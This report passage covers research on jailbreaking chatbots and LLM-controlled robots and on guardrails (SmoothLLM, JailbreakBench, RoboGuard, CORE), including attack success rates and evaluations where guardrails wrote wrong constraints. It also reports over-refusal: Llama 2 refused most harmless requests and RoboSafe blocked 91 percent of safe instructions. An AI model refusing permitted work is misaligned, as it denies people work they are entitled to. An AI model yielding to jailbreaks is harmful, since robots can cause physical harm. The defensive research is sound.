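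Results can differ between papers even when the requests are the same. The SmoothLLM paper, the PAIR paper and JailbreakBench all report results for PAIR on Vicuna with the same 100 requests. SmoothLLM reduced the attack's success rate from 82 to 47 percent in the SmoothLLM paper, from 88 to 39 percent in the PAIR paper and from 69 to 55 percent in JailbreakBench. It therefore blocked more than half of the successful attacks in the PAIR paper but only a fifth in JailbreakBench. One likely reason is that the PAIR paper used the same judge to search for jailbreaks and to score them, which favors attacks that merely fool the judge. JailbreakBench doesn't allow submissions to use its judge to search for jailbreaks.

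SmoothLLM also did worse on the benchmark than in the original paper, which had reported near-zero success for an attack based on random search. Chao and colleagues found that this attack succeeded against SmoothLLM 0 percent of the time on Llama 2 and 4 percent on GPT-3.5, but 56 percent on GPT-4 and 68 percent on Vicuna. Another defense, Erase-and-Check, held the same attack to between 8 and 25 percent on all four models. These figures are lower bounds on the attack's success rate, because the researchers reused attacks designed for undefended models. The tests also used models from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the defenses would perform on current ones.

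The harmless requests help identify models that seem safe because they refuse too much. Even without a defense, Llama 2 refused more than 60 percent of them, compared with 9 percent for Vicuna. Some of those requests were borderline, but this caution probably explains part of Llama 2's low attack success rates.

Publishing working jailbreaks could help attackers. The researchers shared the jailbreaks with leading AI companies before releasing them. They argued that most attack code was already public and that developers could use the archive to train models to resist attacks.

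### Did the assurance programs produce this research?

The jailbreak papers came after years of defense-funded research on assurance at Penn. Comparing authorship and funding is one way to check whether the papers were a product of those programs. The comparison below includes a 2026 article in *Science Robotics* on robot safety. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists that article's authors and funders.

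| Research | Authors who worked or studied at Penn | Funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Network verification, Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) | Fazlyab, Morari, Pappas | DARPA Assured Autonomy, National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| Image classifiers, Robey and colleagues (2020) | Robey, Hassani, Pappas | DARPA Assured Autonomy, Air Force, NSF, Army Research Laboratory |
| Chatbot benchmark, Chao and colleagues (2024) | Chao, Robey, Dobriban, Pappas, Hassani, Wong | NSF, Amazon (partly through Penn's ASSET center), Army Research Office, Sloan Foundation |
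| Robot jailbreaks, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) | Robey, Ravichandran, Kumar, Hassani, Pappas | NSF, Army Research Laboratory, ASSET |
| Robot safety, Penn Engineering (2026) | Robey, Ravichandran, Kumar, Hassani, Pappas | DARPA SAFRON, Army Research Laboratory, NSF, Coefficient Giving |

Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas wrote the SmoothLLM paper, and Chao, Robey, Dobriban, Hassani, Pappas and Wong wrote the PAIR paper. Neither paper has a funding acknowledgment before its references, where authors usually put one.

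Assured Autonomy directly supported the research on image classifiers, but it does not appear in the acknowledgments of any of the jailbreak papers. For JailbreakBench, Robey, Hassani and Pappas credit EnCORE, an NSF institute for data science. Wong credits an Amazon award for research on "Adversarial Manipulation of Prompting Interfaces," the only grant in these acknowledgments whose title describes jailbreaking. The benchmark also had six authors from ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, who had their own funders.

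One defense grant connects the image research with the robot papers. Papers from 2020, 2024 and 2026 list the same Army Research Laboratory award, for a research alliance on collaborating intelligent machines. Penn Engineering also credits the laboratory and NSF with funding the robot jailbreak research. The chatbot benchmark's acknowledgments don't list the Army award.

Penn's ASSET center (AI-Enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy) had a more direct role. It gave Robey an Amazon-funded fellowship and supported the 2024 robot paper. It also publicized SmoothLLM by republishing Magubane's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, an article from the university news outlet Penn Today in which Robey described the defense. None of this shows that the center set the research agenda.

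Pappas, Hassani and Robey account for most of the overlap in people across this work. Lee, who led Penn's Assured Autonomy project, did not co-author any of the jailbreak papers, nor did Alur, Sokolsky or Weimer. The PRECISE Center does not appear in those papers' funding acknowledgments. Wong and Dobriban worked on the chatbot papers but not the robot papers.

SmoothLLM also resembles the assurance projects in method. It puts a check around a component that nobody can fully trust, and proves something about the result under a stated assumption. Its vote is similar to the way SPARCS outvoted a corrupted speed sensor, but SPARCS relied on most sensors being untouched, while every copy of the prompt in SmoothLLM starts with the same attack. However, Robey and colleagues trace their method to randomized smoothing, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers. The closest earlier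 method they cite is a 2023 technique by Anton Xue, Alur and Wong for making explanations of a model's decisions more stable. Alur's work on that technique links SmoothLLM to the assurance projects, but SmoothLLM is at least as closely linked to Carnegie Mellon through Kolter. He co-wrote both GCG and one of the main papers on randomized smoothing, as well as Wong's early research on robust networks.

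Assured Autonomy helped pay for the research on robust classifiers that Robey did before turning to language models, but there is no sign that it funded or directed the jailbreak papers.

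## Safeguards for robots controlled by language models

A language model can control a robot by turning a request into a list of actions for the robot's software to carry out. In October 2024, Robey, Ravichandran, Kumar, Hassani and Pappas reported getting three such systems to accept harmful commands with a 100 percent success rate. They said they had told the manufacturers before publishing. In a Penn Engineering announcement, Pappas said that language models were at the time "just not safe enough when integrated with the physical world." Robey argued that finding such weaknesses makes systems safer, because developers can then test and train against them.

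The group later built two guardrails, which are checks outside a model that block or change unsafe outputs or actions. RoboGuard checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. CORE limits the robot's movements while it drives, and is meant to handle ordinary mistakes as much as attacks.

### DARPA's SAFRON program

DARPA took up the same problem in *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, a call for proposals that closed in January 2025. It concerns robots that use foundation models, which are large, broadly trained networks such as language models. These robots take instructions in ordinary language and work in places that nobody has described to them in advance. DARPA asked how, and to what extent, engineers can assure that the robots "will behave only as directed and intended."

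DARPA judged existing methods inadequate. Formal verifiers for neural networks had worked in narrow scenarios but did not scale to large foundation models. For example, Ivanov and colleagues had timed Verisig on networks with up to 128 neurons per layer, whereas the model inside CORE has 27 billion adjustable weights. Training a model to behave well was not robust, and models could still hallucinate, show false confidence or give in to jailbreaks. No method covered the complex situations that a robot may meet in an open environment. This problem also affects the Assured Autonomy approach of design-time proofs and run-time monitors, because engineers can only prove or monitor requirements that somebody has written down.

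SAFRON made small awards of $100,000 to $300,000 for up to a year of one researcher's time. DARPA accepted probabilistic assurances if their assumptions were clear. It also accepted negative results, such as a proof that a short instruction can always make a certain kind of robot misbehave. SAFRON helped fund CORE, among other projects.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey, Kumar, Pappas and Hassani released RoboGuard in March 2025 and published it in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026. They wanted a guardrail that takes a robot's surroundings into account. A delivery robot should stay out of a construction site, for instance, but a robot that searches for disaster victims may have to enter one. RoboGuard works in four steps:

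1. An engineer writes general safety rules, such as "keep exits clear."
2. The robot supplies a map of the scene, which lists places and objects and how they connect.
3. A language model applies the rules to the map and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events.
4. An algorithm checks the robot's plan against the constraints. If the plan violates one, RoboGuard changes the plan to comply while keeping as much of the user's request as possible.

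Suppose the map shows a lab, a corridor and a doorway that leads to a fire exit. From the rule about exits, the language model could write

G(doorway → X ¬doorway).

Here "doorway" means that the robot is in the doorway, G means "at every step," X means "at the next step," and ¬ means "not." Whenever the robot is in the doorway, it must be somewhere else one step later, so it can drive through but not stop there.

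Suppose a user asks the robot to take a crate to the doorway and wait. The plan puts the robot in the corridor at step 1 and in the doorway at steps 2 and 3, which violates the constraint. A corrected plan could have the robot wait in the corridor. But if the language model had omitted the constraint for this doorway, the algorithm would have approved the original plan.

RoboGuard's developers reported that, in tests with jailbreak attacks, it cut the rate at which the robot executed unsafe plans from 92 percent to less than 2.5 percent, with no loss of performance on safe tasks.

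### CORE

Unlike RoboGuard, which needs a map and treats a plan as a list of separate actions, CORE works without a map and controls the robot's movement. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) designed CORE for dangers that a robot must recognize on sight. For example, the floor around a wet floor sign may be slippery, but a robot that only avoids collisions would drive past the sign because it takes up little space.

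CORE sends camera images to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. The model lists safe and unsafe regions using four relations: on a surface, near an object, around an object, and between several objects. For the wet floor sign, it should mark the floor as safe and the area around the sign as unsafe. For a row of traffic cones, it should mark the space between the cones as unsafe.

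The model must also write out its reasoning. On 100 test images it identified 91 percent of safe regions and 85 percent of unsafe ones. Without the written reasoning, these figures fell to 61 and 77 percent.

CORE then applies the rules to specific locations. A second network finds the sign and the floor in the image, and CORE uses depth measurements to place them on a grid of 20-centimeter cells. It counts how often successive observations mark each cell as safe or unsafe. A cell with six safe observations and four unsafe ones has an estimated 60 percent chance of being safe, and CORE accepts it because the threshold is 50 percent.

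#### The control barrier function

A control barrier function keeps the robot inside the resulting safe region. In CORE, this function h(x) is the distance from the robot's position x to the edge of the region, counted as positive inside and negative outside. The robot moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command to its motors and f and g describe its physics. CORE allows only commands that satisfy

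∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the robot's maximum speed toward the edge shrinks to zero as it gets there. Ravichandran and colleagues used α(h) = 0.25h, which lets the robot approach at up to 0.5 meters per second when it is two meters from the edge and up to 0.25 meters per second when it is one meter away.

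CORE chooses the allowed command closest to the one the robot's own controller requested. If the controller requests 1 meter per second straight toward an edge 2 meters away, CORE halves the speed, but it leaves the command unchanged if the robot is moving parallel to the edge.

The inequality only keeps the robot inside the region that CORE classifies as safe. If an update marks the robot's current position as unsafe, the robot is already in danger. CORE must therefore detect each hazard before the robot reaches it, although the vision-language model takes about four seconds per image.

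#### The probabilistic guarantee

Ravichandran and colleagues proved a limit on how often the robot will enter a danger that CORE has missed. They give the robot a risk score of c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest undetected danger and c and ℓ are positive constants. The score rises as the robot approaches the danger and peaks at c/ℓ when the robot reaches it. If the average score is at most 5 percent of the peak, the robot can be at the danger in at most 5 percent of cases, since otherwise the average would be higher.

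This argument covers a single moment. A result called Ville's inequality extends it to a whole trip, provided that the score is never expected to rise from one step to the next. The theorem states that the robot's chance of ever entering an unsafe region is at most δ if three assumptions hold:

- The robot starts with no danger within a certain radius, which was 4 meters in the calculation.
- The robot makes enough observations along the way to keep the average score at or below (δ − γ)c/ℓ.
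- CORE detects dangers at least as often as assumed, except in a fraction γ of situations.

The researchers found settings that satisfy the theorem for δ = 0.1, with a third of that risk assigned to γ. If the assumptions hold, this guarantees that at most one trip in ten is unsafe. That limit is still far above the error rate of one in a billion that the National Academies committee wanted.

The assumption about detection is the hardest to check. If the vision-language model misses 15 percent of dangers in single images and its errors are independent, it will miss only about 2 percent twice in a row. But if glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next one too. Ravichandran and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a pessimistic detection rate based on the 100 test images. They acknowledged that the guarantee depends on this calibration.

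#### Results

The main tests took place in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the runs, the controller steered the robot toward a danger, such as an area behind a line of cones or a working forklift, and the guardrail had to stop the robot from reaching it. In the other half, the route was safe and the guardrail had to let the robot finish. An "oracle" version of CORE received the correct rules in advance. In another version, a language model wrote the rules before the robot had seen anything.

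| Method | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules written in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Collision avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

CORE did almost as well as the oracle, and the third row shows how much it gained from inferring rules on the spot. It failed on two unsafe tasks because the model recognized the danger too late. The dangers in these tests matched the general categories in the model's instructions, such as hazard signs and barriers, so the results are weaker evidence of how CORE handles other kinds of danger.

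Ravichandran and colleagues cite the 93 percent success rate on unsafe tasks as support for their 90 percent guarantee, but 28 successes in 30 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 78 to 99 percent.

On a real Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and let the robot complete 13 of 15 safe ones. In most of the failures, CORE had misidentified objects or gotten a hazard's location wrong. The calibration measured only whether the vision-language model had described the right regions, so the 90 percent figure does not account for these errors.

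### Why refusal is not enough for robots

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* with Pappas as senior author, made the general case for such safeguards. Alignment, or training a model to act in line with human values, has largely taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Pappas told Penn Engineering that alignment research had made substantial progress for chatbots but not for robots. He said robots must be able to tell when an ordinary instruction "becomes dangerous because of what's in the room." His example was that a robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

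The stronger argument for separating robot safety from chatbot safety is that the danger may appear only in the robot's surroundings. A request to pour the water is harmless as text, and only the robot's sensors can show that a hand is in the way, so training the model to refuse harmful sentences doesn't help. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* draws the contrast too sharply when it calls chatbot safety absolute because a chatbot should never provide a bomb recipe, whoever asks. Chatbots also receive borderline requests, and JailbreakBench showed that some models refuse too many of them.

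The article proposes three lines of defense:

- explicit safety rules, sometimes called an AI constitution, in the standing instructions that a model receives
- safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system
- training data that includes information about which actions are safe and when

RoboGuard and CORE are examples of the second. They could complement each other. RoboGuard could reject a plan to wait in a fire exit, and CORE could steer the robot around a wet floor sign that isn't on the map.

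Two months earlier, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M, Purdue, Amazon and NVIDIA had reached a similar conclusion in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They argued that training alone cannot guarantee safety, because nothing stops an unsafe action when a well-trained model fails. A filter on the robot's movements can prevent a collision but cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. Checks on the plan can catch that, but Kim and colleagues warned that those that use language models, including RoboGuard, are themselves open to hallucination and manipulation.

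### When the guardrail makes the mistake

Two independent evaluations from October 2026 suggest that this warning is justified. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard against their own method, RuleGraph, and traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to incorrect constraints from its language model. In one case, an instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. The model wrote a constraint that forbade the robot to turn the oven *off*, and RoboGuard approved the plan. In another, the model forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it and putting it in a closet.

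Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guardrails in a simulated household. They used five attack methods and 300 harmful instructions, with risks such as fire and poisoning. The table compares their results for RoboGuard with those of its developers and of Taheri and colleagues.

| Test | Harmful outcomes without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
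|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests | 92% | below 2.5% |
| 70 harmful requests from the RoboGuard paper, Taheri and colleagues | 98.6% | 5.7% |
| 97 long instructions, most of them partly safe, Taheri and colleagues | 100% | 9.3% |
| Household tasks, Wang and colleagues | 47.7% | 23.9% |

The first three rows count harmful plans, while the last counts harm that occurred in the simulator, so the percentages are not fully comparable. Even so, RoboGuard prevented more than 90 percent of the harm in each of the first three tests but only half in the household test. When Taheri and colleagues tested RoboGuard on requests from its own paper, it did nearly as well as in its developers' tests. Its failure rate on those requests rose from 5.7 to 10 percent when the attacker could see its constraints and decisions.

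In the household tests, Wang and colleagues found that RoboGuard never intervened in 82 percent of the harmful cases. This is hard to reconcile with the fall of 24 percentage points in the rate of harm, because interventions in the other 18 percent of cases could have lowered it by at most 18 points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again, but replanning is itself an intervention. They may have counted some replanned cases as having no intervention, or something else may have reduced the harm. The fall in harmful outcomes is therefore better evidence than the 82 percent figure.

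When it checked only the text of the instruction, Llama Guard 3 Vision, a general safety classifier, did slightly better than RoboGuard. It reduced harm to 20.1 percent and wrongly blocked fewer than 3 percent of safe instructions. It also added little delay, whereas safe tasks took 2.8 times as long with RoboGuard as with no guardrail. RoboSafe, another guardrail, cut harm to 5.8 percent but blocked 91 percent of safe instructions, which would make a robot almost useless.

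Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may write better constraints. Taheri and colleagues ran one test with a newer model, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it didn't help. RoboGuard still let 10 percent of the 70 attacks through.

Taheri and colleagues also measured how often a robot refuses the harmful part of an instruction and completes the rest. The robot handled 16 of the 97 long instructions correctly with RoboGuard and 81 with RuleGraph, which also let no attacks through. The test favors RuleGraph because its developers wrote these instructions to measure this ability.

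RuleGraph evaluates each part of an instruction separately and then checks candidate plans against each safety rule. When Taheri and colleagues merged the separate rule checks into one, 2 percent of attacks succeeded and the share of correctly handled instructions fell from 84 to 67 percent. This supports the *Science Robotics* article's case for several checks. But all of RuleGraph's checks ran on the same language model, so they could all make the same mistakes.
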